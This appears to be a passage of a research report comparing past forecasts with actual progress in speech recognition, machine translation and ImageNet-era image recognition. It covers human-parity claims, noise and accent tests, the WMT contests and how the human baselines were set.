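Companies also have an incentive to tune their systems to tests that everyone can download. To discourage this, Hugging Face added private test recordings of conversation and of Australian, British, Canadian and Indian accents, as described in *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026). Hugging Face calls tests of scripted American speech "often saturated", meaning the best systems have little room left to improve on them.

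Neither leaderboard includes a human score, so neither can show whether machines match people. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) offers a rough comparison on ordinary American radio. Its automatic transcripts differed from a person's in 5.14% of words, twice the 2.57% difference between two people's transcripts of the same clips. The researchers nevertheless call the gap modest.

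### Accented speech in noise

In the 2016 survey, machine learning researchers predicted when machines would transcribe speech in varied accents and a noisy environment as well as a typical human. This standard is much easier to meet than IBM's, because typical listeners make many mistakes in noise.

The study that most closely addresses this question is *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise*, from early 2024. It tested four speech recognisers on noisy recordings of people speaking English as a second language. Whisper was at least as accurate as human listeners, but the other three were not. A later review, *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* (Aldholmi, 2026), limits this result to the large version of Whisper and to noise that was not too strong.

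Other experiments leave out accents but test noise more thoroughly. *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared recognisers with native British listeners on recordings with static or pub noise, including some of speakers wearing cotton face masks. The University of Zurich's announcement of the results, *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, reports that the newest Whisper model beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where it matched them. The sentences came without context and their words were hard to predict, so Whisper was not simply guessing well. But when listeners missed part of a sentence, they usually wrote down a fragment, while Whisper was more likely to fill the gap with something completely wrong. For many purposes that is worse, because the reader cannot tell that anything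 is missing.

In the Hamburg experiment, 20 people got 85.6% of the words right in noise, while two speech recognisers, one of them Whisper, got 94–95% right. The participants could replay the recordings, but they came from "diverse backgrounds" and may not all have been native speakers, which would have lowered their score.

Speech recognisers do less well on tests of the kind used to diagnose hearing loss. Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* rates modern recognisers as anywhere from normal to mildly impaired. Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, also found the largest Whisper model mildly impaired on unpredictable American sentences, although they estimated that it could outperform people with normal hearing where there was no echo. It did worse in German.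 In rooms with echo, people could understand half the words in about four times as much noise as Whisper could.

Aldholmi tested people and Whisper on Arabic speech mixed with the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. When the noise had ten times the power of the speech, 20 typical listeners got 60% of the words right and Whisper got 55%. The difference across all noise levels was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few listeners. Ten blind listeners got 85% right, so even in very heavy noise some people can do much better than the typical listener.

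For English, 2024 is a reasonable date for this milestone, because researchers showed that year that machines could transcribe speech as well as people. The systems they tested were already one or two years old, so it may have been feasible as early as 2022. The conclusion is less certain for everyday noise than for static, and it does not extend to other languages. However, most of these experiments tested Whisper, and the best systems of 2026 are considerably more accurate. They would probably also outperform typical listeners in a noisy pub, but this has not been tested.

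### What a careful transcriber can do and machines cannot

Machines still transcribe some kinds of recordings less well than a careful person, who can replay a difficult passage, work out who is speaking, and get used to an unfamiliar voice. The machines' failures have several causes.

Speech recognisers still make many errors in meetings, where people interrupt each other and a microphone across the room picks up echo along with their voices. In CHiME-8, a 2024 contest for recognising distant speech, even the best entries using a single microphone channel got more than 20% of words wrong on recordings of office meetings, counting words credited to the wrong speaker. Extra speakers also cause errors in *PAREDA* (2026), a collection of discussions between language researchers with various accents. With an extra speaker and speech sped up by half, three recent recognisers had error rates in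 the low to mid-20s per cent, about twice as high as with the extra speaker alone.

*Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes an experiment in which people and Google's speech recogniser were tested on identifying New Jersey licence plates in damaged radio recordings. People did significantly better at every level of damage, and their lead grew as the gaps in the signal got longer. Licence plates are nearly random strings, so knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help. The recogniser was a general-purpose one, and one trained on licence plates would presumably have done better.

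*Beyond Word Error Rate* (November 2026) reports that four current dictation systems left out 26–32% of whispered words but made hardly any errors on normal speech. At least one of the four failed because the researchers had put a separate speech detector in front of it, which discarded whispers as silence. When they made the detector less strict, the share of missing words fell from 32.2% to 5.7%. The other systems in the test missed at most 3% of whispered words, so machines can transcribe whispers, but how well they do so depends heavily on the product.

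*Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) reports word error rates of 5–24% for recognisers when Dutch children read aloud in quiet conditions. In noisier recordings with more reading mistakes, the rates were 70–111%, too high for the transcripts to be useful. The researchers had trained some of their models on the quieter collection, so the contrast is somewhat exaggerated.

**Illness and disability.** In *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026), Whisper made errors on an average of 9–18% of German speakers' words, depending on the task. Its error rate was lowest for healthy people, higher for those with mild cognitive impairment and highest for those with dementia. People made the reference transcripts, so a careful transcriber could evidently understand the recordings.

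Dysarthria, a weakness or poor control of the muscles used in speaking, varies much more from person to person. *Automatic Speech Recognition and Acoustic Analysis for Dysarthria Assessment in Telerehabilitation* describes a small pilot in which the machine did better than most untrained listeners on one patient's speech. It did worse than all of them on another patient's sentences, even though none of the listeners was a native English speaker.

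*Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) covers a harder case, a Czech speaker with severe dysarthria and a breathing tube in the neck. Eight strangers could understand essentially nothing the speaker said. The best of the speaker's four assistants got 42% of characters wrong, which was still better than a recogniser built for this one voice. That assistant was used to understanding the speaker by sound alone and knew roughly what to expect. A recogniser might match the assistant if it had more recordings of the speaker, but few people with such conditions have many.

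*Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025) found that Whisper got 3.64% of words wrong on a widely used set of recordings and did worse on speakers from north-east and south-east Scotland. According to the paper, Whisper may have seen the easier set in training, and differences in how people wrote the transcripts may explain part of the gap. In *PAREDA*, Whisper made more errors on Australian speakers (18%) than on Indian speakers (about 10%), so a less familiar accent does not always lead to more errors.

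The differences between languages are much larger. About 117,000 of Whisper's 680,000 hours of training audio were in languages other than English, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025). That is an average of about 1,200 hours for each of 96 languages, and many had far less. The situation has since improved. In *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026), Microsoft AI reports an average error rate of 5.2% over 60 languages, on sentences read aloud. A Meta system covers more than 1,600 languages. But people speak roughly 7,000, and most of those still have no usable recogniser.

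Machines have therefore not yet reached the milestone if it means transcribing any recording that a careful human transcriber could handle. That standard is very strict, because failing on one kind of recording is enough to miss it, and no single human transcriber could meet it in every language either. Restricting it to English would remove the problem of missing languages, but not the problems with distant microphones and disordered speech.

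### Captions and public records

Moore's surveys asked when television captioning would be "automatic and pervasive", which depends on adoption as well as accuracy. Automatic captions were widespread online by the early 2010s, but television has moved more slowly. *From Speech to Subtitles* (2025) tested four recognisers on Italian programmes. On a science programme, none had an error rate above 20%, and some of the errors were counted only because human editors had changed the speakers' words in the reference subtitles. The recognisers also produced text for songs, which the broadcaster did not want transcribed.

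So "automatic and pervasive" captioning came true for online video in the early 2010s, but probably hasn't yet for television. There seems to be no count of how many channels caption their programmes without people. Speech recognisers are largely accurate enough for television. Some broadcasters met Canada's standard in 2020–21 with staff supplying the names, and recognisers have improved a lot since.

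Japan's House of Representatives has used speech recognition to draft its official record since 2011, and the parliaments of Iceland and Estonia later adopted similar systems. In all three, people edit the draft before it becomes the record. The survey's statement about public proceedings therefore began to come true in one parliament in 2011 if a machine draft counts as automatic transcription, but it has not yet come true if it means that courts and parliaments generally do without human transcribers and editors.

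Better accuracy alone may not change this soon. At an ordinary speaking speed of 150 words a minute, an error rate of 2% means three mistakes a minute. Most would be harmless, but a missing "not" in a witness's testimony could decide a case, so a court needs someone who can vouch for the transcript's accuracy.

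## What was forecast for machine translation, and what happened?

The best-documented forecasts about translation from before 2016 concern speech, but most of the evidence about what machines have achieved concerns text. This makes some of the forecasts difficult to score, because speech is harder to translate than text. The machine has to recognise the words before translating them, and it usually mistranslates a word it has misheard.

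### Translating telephones

The 1990 Bell Labs abstract *Voice Communication Between Humans and Machines* predicted that "flawless automatic translation of spoken language" would not exist by 2001. This was correct, but it was a very safe prediction because even people don't translate flawlessly.

Kurzweil was much bolder. He expected that in the 2000s translating telephones would let two people talk without sharing a language. Moore put this prediction to speech researchers at the ASRU workshops from 2003 onwards, and later added two more statements about spoken translation. Moore and Marxer give these median years, with the share who answered "never" in brackets:

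| Statement | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating telephones let two people across the globe talk without a common language | 2030 (6%) | 2040 (11%) | 2035 (0%) | 2034 (0%) |
| Most multilingual people talk to each other through speech translation on mobile devices | not asked | 2060 (40%) | 2044 (15%) | 2037 (5%) |
| Machines translate a voice as well as a human interpreter | not asked | not asked | 2050 (15%) | 2036 (0%) |

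The expected date for translating telephones became ten years later between 2003 and 2009, then slightly earlier. The expected date for matching an interpreter became 14 years earlier between 2015 and 2021. In 2015 respondents expected translating telephones 15 years before machines could match an interpreter, but in 2021 they expected them only two years before. The second statement is odd because multilingual people need translation less than anyone else, which may be why so many respondents in 2009 answered "never".

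Translating telephones arrived earlier than the researchers expected. In December 2014, Microsoft opened a preview of Skype Translator, which translated internet calls between English and Spanish. The median respondent at the workshop a year later still expected translating telephones to be 20 years away. In January 2024, Samsung built call translation into the phone app of its Galaxy S24, and Apple added a similar feature to iPhones in 2025.

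Whether Kurzweil or the researchers made the better forecast depends on which product counts. If Skype counts, Kurzweil's date was about 5 years too early and the researchers' 2003 median was 16 years too late. If the feature has to come with an ordinary phone, Kurzweil was about 15 years too early and the researchers were 6 years too late. The 2021 respondents still gave 2034, possibly because they read the statement as covering any two people, whatever their languages, which no product does.

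Funders also set dated targets. In 2005 DARPA started a programme called GALE to translate Arabic and Chinese text and broadcasts into English. Its contractors had to meet accuracy targets that rose as the programme went on. Accuracy was measured by how much a human editor had to change the machine's output to give it the right meaning. Such targets are weak evidence of what anyone expected, because an agency may set them high to push its contractors.

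### From counting phrases to neural networks

When Moore ran the 2003 survey, the leading method in research was statistical. IBM researchers had developed it around 1990 using the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence *f*, the system looks for the English sentence *e* that gives the highest value of

P(f | e) × P(e)

The first term is the probability of the French sentence given the English one, which the system estimates from sentences that people have translated. The second is the probability that someone would write the English sentence at all, which it estimates from English text alone. The first term favours translations with the right meaning and the second favours fluent ones. Later versions matched short phrases instead of single words, and Google Translate used this method from 2006. It often made mistakes when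 the two languages order words very differently, because it chose each phrase by looking at only a few neighbouring words.

Neural translation systems read the whole source sentence *x* and then write the translation one word at a time. Each word depends on the source and on everything written so far:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

At each step, a mechanism called attention gives more weight to the source words that matter most for the next word, which makes the output much more fluent.

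Google began switching its translation service to neural networks in 2016. Its researchers wrote that the new system "approaches the accuracy achieved by average bilingual human translators" on some test sets. They also noted that their judges had not always understood the sentences they were rating, because they saw each one without its context. A bolder claim in 2018 had the same problem.

### What Microsoft measured in 2018

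In March 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that people generally considered human quality unattainable and that earlier announcements of this kind had been too optimistic.

The test articles came from the 2017 contest of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. The researchers hired bilingual crowd workers to rate, from 0 to 100, how accurately an English translation conveyed the meaning of a Chinese sentence. The workers saw one sentence and one translation at a time, and did not know whether a person or a machine had produced the translation. The researchers then adjusted for some workers giving higher ratings than others, and defined parity as no statistically significant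 difference between the machine's scores and the human translator's.

| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best research system | 69.0 |
| Human translation from scratch, ordered by Microsoft | 68.5 |
| Google Translate's output, edited by people | 67.3 |
| Sogou, the best system in the 2017 contest | 62.3 |
| The contest's own human translation | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's public translation service, October 2017 | 56.0 |
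| Google Translate, October 2017 | 54.1 |

The first two rows are the basis for the parity claim. But the public could not use the system in the top row. It combined nine neural models, each of which proposed eight translations of every sentence, and then picked the best candidate. The services the public did use scored 13 to 15 points lower.

The definition of parity also favors machines, because a small study can fail to find a significant difference simply by having too few ratings. Microsoft collected many ratings, over 1,800 for each system in the table, but they all came from three rounds on the same set of sentences. When the researchers repeated the test on three new sets, the human translation scored higher than the best machine every time, by 0.4, 2.1 and 1.4 points, though no single difference was significant. They did not pool the sets because this could have distorted the adjustment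 for each judge's habits, but pooling might well have revealed a small human lead.

### How whole documents and original texts changed the result

Within months, two groups re-examined the result using Microsoft's published data. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that judges reading one sentence at a time could not see the machine's worst mistakes. The system translated each sentence separately, so it could not keep track of what an article had already said.

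Läubli and colleagues retested Microsoft's human translation and its best system's output, replacing the crowd workers with eight professional translators averaging nearly 14 years of experience. The judges saw both translations and chose the better one or called it a tie, instead of rating one translation. Each judge did this for single sentences and for whole articles of about eight sentences. Four judges saw the Chinese text and chose the translation that better expressed its meaning, while the other four saw only the translations and chose the better English. The researchers mixed in some translations with scrambled words to catch careless judges.

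| Question and material | Preferred the human | Preferred the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 86 | 103 |
| Meaning, whole articles | 104 | 74 |
| Quality of English, single sentences | 106 | 66 |
| Quality of English, whole articles | 99 | 44 |

Like Microsoft's crowd workers, the professionals saw no significant difference in how well the two translations conveyed the meaning when they judged single sentences. When they judged whole articles, they significantly preferred the human translation. One article was about an app whose name the human always translated as "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Most of these names look plausible in a single sentence, but a reader of the whole article might think it was about three different apps.

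The third row of the table shows that judges who saw only the English clearly preferred the human translation even on single sentences, so this weakness in the machine's output had nothing to do with context. Microsoft's test would have missed it because Microsoft had asked only about meaning. The study by Läubli and colleagues also has limits, since it was small and its judges often disagreed.

Antonio Toral and colleagues, working at the same time, raised a different objection. About half of the Chinese articles in the test had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text and often keeps some of the first language's phrasing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate back into English. Läubli and colleagues had avoided this problem by using only articles originally written in Chinese. When Toral and colleagues considered only such articles,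 the human translation was judged better than the machine's. They also found that professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did and were better at telling human and machine translations apart.

Microsoft's result therefore still holds, but only for isolated sentences, on which crowd workers could not distinguish the system from a human translator. In 2018 the system could not translate a news article as well as a professional.

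The dispute came up again at WMT 2019, where the organisers' results suggested that machines had matched or beaten human translators in three cases. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) repeated the comparison with more context and better-qualified judges, and rejected every claim except parity for English to German. News translation from English to German in 2019 is therefore probably the earliest case of parity with professionals to survive close scrutiny.

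### How machines compared with professionals in 2025

By the mid-2020s most of the best translation systems were large language models, which can take in a whole document at once. This removed the main cause of the mistakes that Läubli and colleagues had found. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reported that the human translation was best, or tied for best, in 7 of 11 language pairs. In the other four, at least one machine did significantly better.

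The 2025 contest is the most thorough comparison so far. It used only texts originally written in the source language and showed judges the surrounding document. In most language pairs the judges marked each error and then gave every passage a score from 0 to 100. The organisers also used software to pick out news articles, social media posts and speech that looked especially difficult to translate. These are the scores from Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*:

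| Translation | Human | Best machine | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | Professional translators |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | Professional translators |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | Professional translators or linguists |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | Crowd workers |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | Crowd workers |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | Crowd workers |
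| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | Linguists, students and others |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | Crowd workers |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | Linguists, students and others |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | Crowd workers |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | Professional translators or linguists |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | Linguists, students and others |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | Crowd workers |

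All these differences are statistically significant. In two more pairs, professional translators classified the errors and a formula turned them into a score. The human translation was better from Japanese to Chinese, and tied with the two best machines from English to Korean. Across the fifteen pairs with a human translation, the best machine beat it in nine, tied in one and lost in five. The sixteenth pair, English to Italian, had no human translation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine, or tied for the best, in 14 of the 16 pairs.

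The choice of judges may still matter as much as it did in 2018. The human translation came first or tied for first in five of the six language pairs judged by professional translators or linguists, but in only one of the nine judged by others. Professionals may notice errors that others miss. But they also judged different languages, including Icelandic and Estonian, for which there is much less training text, so the languages may explain part of the difference.

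English to Chinese is the clearest win for machines, because the judges, who included professionals, still placed ten machines above the human translation. The 13-point lead in Russian is less impressive, because the organisers also had two language models score the human translations, and the Russian ones received the lowest marks of all. Kocmi and colleagues caution that agencies produced the human translations without the careful revision that a published book or a sworn translation would get. The machines therefore beat ordinary professional work, which is what most customers buy, but not necessarily the best that professionals can do.

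A translation researcher re-evaluated the Serbian translations of 40 of the documents. Gemini still clearly beat the human translation, although the official judges seemed to have underrated the human translation. The researcher also marked passages that sounded especially natural in Serbian, which made up about 4% of the human translation and 3.5% of Gemini's. GemTrans, a weaker system, had the most, at nearly 6%, but it also made many grammatical errors.

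The Maasai result can't show whether machines matched human translators, because the judges considered both translations almost worthless. The human translation scored under 10, which suggests that something went wrong with the translation or the judging, and the judges rarely agreed with each other. Machines often wrote Swahili instead of Maasai, an unrelated language that many Maasai people also speak. Similarly, many systems translating into Egyptian Arabic wrote the standard Arabic of books and newspapers instead of the dialect, and received very low scores. GPT-4.1 nearly matched the human translation in Egyptian Arabic, but Gemini was 18 points behind.

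### Speech, fiction and unusual text

Results also varied by type of text. The best English-to-Estonian system scored 97 on fiction, 89 on social media posts, 83 on news and 71 on speech. Speech was the hardest overall, probably because most systems worked from automatic transcripts that were made with Whisper and contained errors. The judges could watch the original video, so they could tell when a system had translated a word that the speaker never said.

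Fiction got the highest scores despite its reputation for being especially hard to translate, but this is weak evidence that machines can translate novels well. The English fiction consisted of two chapters of one amateur story from a fan fiction website, and the organisers had not selected it for difficulty. Judges who look for errors may also give a high score to a translation that is correct but dull.

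Researchers also contributed tests designed to expose weaknesses. Even the best systems still had trouble with non-standard spelling and grammar, specialised vocabulary and grammatical gender in some languages. For example, many languages require the translator to choose whether a doctor or a friend is a man or a woman, which is often unclear in the English text.

### What has changed since 2025

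The models in the 2025 contest are more than a year old, and newer ones have probably reduced or erased some of the human leads. The 2026 contest cannot be used to measure this change because it lacked a comparable human baseline. According to WMT (2026), its reference translations, where it had any, were machine translations that people had corrected or software had selected.

The most recent broad comparison, scored by automatic judges, is in *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's report on its own translation models. Tencent tested dozens of systems in November 2026, partly on 64 less widely supported languages paired with English or Chinese. When translating between these languages and English, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95 out of 100 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 94. Both scored about 95 when translating between English and more widely supported languages, so for these two models the gap between the language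 groups had almost disappeared. Microsoft's translation service scored 79 on the less supported languages and 89 on the others, so people who use a conventional translation service may get much worse results than the best models can deliver.

These scores are not a reliable measure of human parity. The test has no human translations made from scratch for comparison, and its sentences for these languages have been public since 2022, so the models may have been trained on them. The judges were language models, and one of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored its own translations. It came first in Tencent's main ranking, but Claude came first when a different model was the judge.

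Automatic scores have been misleading before. In the 2025 contest, another Tencent system ranked first on automatic measures in all but one language pair, but human judges placed it considerably lower. Its developers had trained it using similar measures, which probably inflated its automatic scores.

Human judges are imperfect too. Tencent asked ten annotators with degrees in English to score 651 translations between Chinese and English. On average, they preferred the same translation as a panel of experts only 55% of the time, while Tencent's automatic judge matched the panel 60% of the time. Even trained people often disagree about which of two good translations is better, so a narrow win for either side is hard to interpret.

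Translations that are good on average can still contain mistakes that matter. Tencent's automatic judge flagged at least one accuracy problem in 56% of its previous model's translations of real-world material. The new model cut the share of translations with a mistranslation by 43%, a large improvement that still leaves many errors.

### Which human translators have machines matched?

The answer depends on whether the standard is a bilingual amateur, a professional translator or an interpreter.

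A bilingual amateur is fluent in both languages but has no training in translation, a standard the 2016 survey also used. Machines reached this level for Chinese news in 2017 or 2018. In Microsoft's test, the best system from the 2017 contest tied with the contest's own human translation, and Microsoft's research system beat that translation. Hassan and colleagues describe Microsoft's system as significantly better than non-professional translators. The comparison was easy, though, because many of the crowd workers who produced such translations knew one of the languages poorly, and some used online translation themselves.

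Machines had reached the amateur standard by 2025 at the latest for translation into Czech, Russian, Ukrainian, Serbian and Chinese, since they beat agency translators. They had probably also reached it for Japanese and Korean, where they came close to professionals or tied with them. It is less clear whether their Icelandic was good enough in 2025, and their Maasai was not. Nobody seems to have compared machines directly with competent amateurs across many languages, so machines may have reached the standard several years earlier.

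Machine translation has reached parity with professional translators in some languages, if the standard is an agency's ordinary work on news, posts and other general text. It probably reached parity on English to German news in 2019. By 2025, machines had surpassed professionals from English to Chinese and, on weaker evidence, from English to Czech, Russian, Ukrainian, Serbian and Bhojpuri, and from Czech to German and Ukrainian. They had tied with professionals in Korean. Professionals were still ahead in Icelandic, Estonian, Japanese and Egyptian Arabic, and from Japanese to Chinese. Those leads may have disappeared in 2026, but no comparable test has shown this. These results do not establish parity for contracts, sworn translations or literature, where a second person usually revises the work and a single error or a flat style can matter a great deal.

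No system has yet been proven to match a professional interpreter in any language. The 2025 contest used recorded clips less than a minute long, and the systems did not have to translate them live. A conference interpreter has to start speaking before the speaker finishes a sentence, and a hospital interpreter may need to notice that a patient has misunderstood a question. Interpreters also leave things out when a speaker talks fast, so a machine could match them without being as accurate as a translator of written text. When the speech is clear and both languages are widely used, the best systems may already be close to parity.

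Call translation on phones shows that machines can do part of an interpreter's job well enough to be useful, but not that they do it as well as an interpreter. Automatic captions were also useful long before they were accurate. The speech researchers' forecasts that machines would match an interpreter in 2050 and 2036 therefore cannot be scored yet. If machines reach that level in the next few years, both forecasts will have been too late, and the 2050 forecast, made in 2015, will have been off by more than two decades.

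## What was forecast for image recognition, and what happened?

Nobody seems to have asked vision researchers every few years when they expected milestones to be reached, as Moore did with speech researchers. Only a handful of individual forecasts survive, and people tend to repeat the ones that later looked foolish. These forecasts can show how particular people went wrong, but not how often vision researchers in general were wrong, or whether their dates tended to be too early or too late.

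### Few dated forecasts before 2012

In 1966 Seymour Papert of MIT proposed that a group of students build a large part of a visual system over one summer. Researchers were still working on the problem decades later.

Forecasts with specific dates are rare from the 1990s. Kurzweil predicted in his 1999 book that by 2009 blind people would have cheap, palm-sized machines that read books and signs aloud. He helped release a handheld reader in 2006, so he was right about the device, but it cost thousands of dollars. Print is also much easier for a computer to recognise than faces or animals. Other forecasters didn't give dates. In *Computers versus Humans*, written when governments were discussing face recognition as a weapon against terrorism, Pavlidis expected some tasks of human intelligence to stay well beyond computers for "the foreseeable future".

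Caution about image recognition was reasonable. Parikh and Zitnick (2010) compared people with machines on several sets of pictures. Machines did almost as well as people on older, contrived sets but far worse on more realistic ones.

### ImageNet from 2010 to 2015

These are the top-5 errors of the winners of the annual ImageNet contest, using only the training photographs that the organisers provided:

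| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Microsoft | 3.6% |

The organisers changed some of the 1,000 categories before the 2011 and 2012 contests, so the first two figures are only roughly comparable with the rest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) calls 2012 the turning point.

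Until then, engineers chose what a system measured in a picture, such as the direction of edges around certain points, and a separate program learned to sort pictures by those measurements. The Toronto team, led by Geoffrey Hinton, instead trained a convolutional neural network directly on the pixels. Such a network slides small filters across the picture and passes the results through more layers of filters. Training adjusts all the filters to reduce mistakes on labelled photographs. The idea dated from the 1980s, but according to *Helping robots see the big picture*, researchers had turned away from it because they lacked the computers and the data.

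In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, Korzekwa estimates that machines took more than 14 years to get from the first attempts at this kind of task to the level of a human beginner, but only three years, from 2012 to 2015, to get from there to superhuman. Anyone who extrapolated from the years before 2012 would have expected much slower progress.

### Karpathy's forecasts of 2011 and 2012

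In 2011 Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student and later head of AI at Tesla, tried to classify 400 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories such as "bird" and "cat". He got about 94% right, and the best program got about 80%. In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (Karpathy, 2011), he thought it would be hard for programs to go above 80%, and that the limit might be 85–90%, because the collection had too few training pictures to cover all the poses and angles in the test. By September 2014 the best networks scored about 92%, and in 2015 they reached 95%, slightly above his own score. He added a note that his prediction had been "way off".

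Karpathy's better-known post, *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (2012), appeared in October 2012, the same month the Toronto team presented its result. It discussed a photograph of Barack Obama. *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (Eversberg, 2024) identifies the scene as a locker room at the University of Texas in 2010, where Obama secretly pressed a toe on the scale while an aide was weighing himself. To get the joke, a viewer has to notice the foot, know how scales work, realise that the man can't see what is happening behind him, and guess that he will be dismayed by the reading. Karpathy concluded that computers were "very, very far" from this.

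In March 2023, a little over ten years after Karpathy's forecast, OpenAI introduced GPT-4 with a demonstration in which it explained why a photograph of a phone plugged into a bulky old monitor cable was funny. Karpathy gave no date, so it is unclear whether ten years counts as "very far". The photograph of Obama is no longer a good test, because Karpathy's explanation of it is online and models have probably been trained on it.

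He doubted that much more data and a clever learning algorithm would be enough, and thought computers might need bodies and years of experience of the world. GPT-4 had no body, and OpenAI trained it on enormous amounts of text and images, which is close to the approach he doubted.

Two months after his post, IBM made a more optimistic forecast that computers would have versions of the human senses within five years. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Machines See* reported this as a forecast that machines would see better by 2018. They did, but the forecast was so vague that it was almost certain to come true.

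### A research team and five years

In the xkcd web cartoon *Tasks*, published on 24 September 2014, someone asks a programmer for an app that checks whether a photograph was taken in a national park. She says it will take a few hours. When asked to check whether the photograph shows a bird, she answers, "I'll need a research team and five years." The caption is about how hard it can be to explain the difference between easy and virtually impossible tasks.

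Within a month the photo-sharing site Flickr had put both features online. PetaPixel's *Flickr Responds to XKCD Challenge* (2014) reported the launch on 21 October. Flickr needed only the location stored with a photograph to tell whether it was taken in a park, and used a convolutional network to tell whether it showed a bird. Flickr said it already had the technology because its vision team had spent "the last year or so" training a network to recognise more than 1,000 things.

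The cartoonist was therefore right that the task needed a research team, but not that it would take five years. The programmer in the cartoon was estimating future work, so the five years can't be counted from 2009, when researchers released ImageNet, although Flickr's achievement depended on the work that followed. Two years after the Toronto result, the cartoonist could still expect a technical audience to agree that recognising a bird was nearly impossible. On the cartoon's tenth anniversary, Willison (2024) called the task "trivially easy" in *XKCD 1425 (Tasks) turns ten years old today*.

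### Where the human score of 5 per cent came from

When Google's network reached an error rate of 6.7% in 2014, Karpathy wondered how well people would do. He built a web page that showed a photograph beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each category. *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (Karpathy, 2014) describes how he considered hiring crowd workers or students, then recruited colleagues in his laboratory. They found the task extremely hard. Even when he cut the list to about 100 likely categories, their error rates were 13–15%.

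Andrej Karpathy ended up measuring human error on the ImageNet test by labelling photographs himself. He practised on 500 and then labelled 1,500 from the test, at about one a minute. His top-5 error was 5.1%, against 6.8% for Google's network on the same photographs. A second person, who had practised on only 100, had a top-5 error of 12.0% on a smaller sample.

The "human" score on ImageNet is therefore the score of one unusually determined researcher, Karpathy. He was tested on only 1,500 photographs, so chance could have moved his error rate by about a percentage point in either direction. In February 2015 Microsoft researchers reported an error rate of 4.94% and described their system as the first to surpass human-level performance, but the difference from Karpathy's score was so small that it is weak evidence for that claim. Microsoft's 3.6% later that year was clearly better than his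 score.

Russakovsky and colleagues attribute 37% of Karpathy's mistakes to fine distinctions, mostly between kinds of animals, since the test includes more than 120 breeds of dog. In another 24%, he had overlooked that the right category was on the list. Most of his mistakes therefore had little to do with eyesight. About a fifth of the network's mistakes involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, which never caused a mistake for Karpathy. Others involved photographs with colour filters, or drawings, statues and toys.

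Karpathy wrote in 2015 that human accuracy "is not a point", because it depends on effort and expertise. He guessed that a group of dedicated experts might reach an error rate of 3%. The 2016 contest winner reached 3.0%, and The M Tank's *A Year in Computer Vision* (2017) judged that machines had probably passed even a group of trained people.

A more careful comparison, *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* by Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, gave a later date. They relabelled 40,000 photographs so that any correct answer would count, then trained five people to do the task. Only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five. On the 590 categories that are objects rather than animals, that person's accuracy was still 4% higher than the best model's. Machines therefore reached parity on ImageNet in 2015 if the standard is Karpathy, or around 2020, except on objects, if it is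 the best of five trained people.

The 2014 paper also predicted that people would soon beat the best systems only with "significant effort, expertise, and time", which came true within months. It suggested that abstract depictions of objects might be harder for machines to recognise than filtered or rotated pictures. The results for drawings below show that this was a fair guess.

None of this meant that computers could see as people do. Piekniewski (2016), in *Just how close are we to solving vision?*, ran a leading ImageNet network on videos he had taken in the street and his office corridors, and argued from the results that vision was not solved. Most people take vision to include understanding what is happening in a scene, which a score for naming the contents of single photographs doesn't measure.

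### A bet for one gelato

In 2014, Berkeley vision researchers Alexei Efros and Jitendra Malik bet on whether computers needed human labels to learn to see. Malik's group had just developed R-CNN, a system that finds and names the objects in a picture. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, the 2013 R-CNN paper, reports a score of 54% on PASCAL VOC, a standard test of this task, against 33% for a leading earlier method. The score combines how many objects a system finds with how many false alarms it raises.

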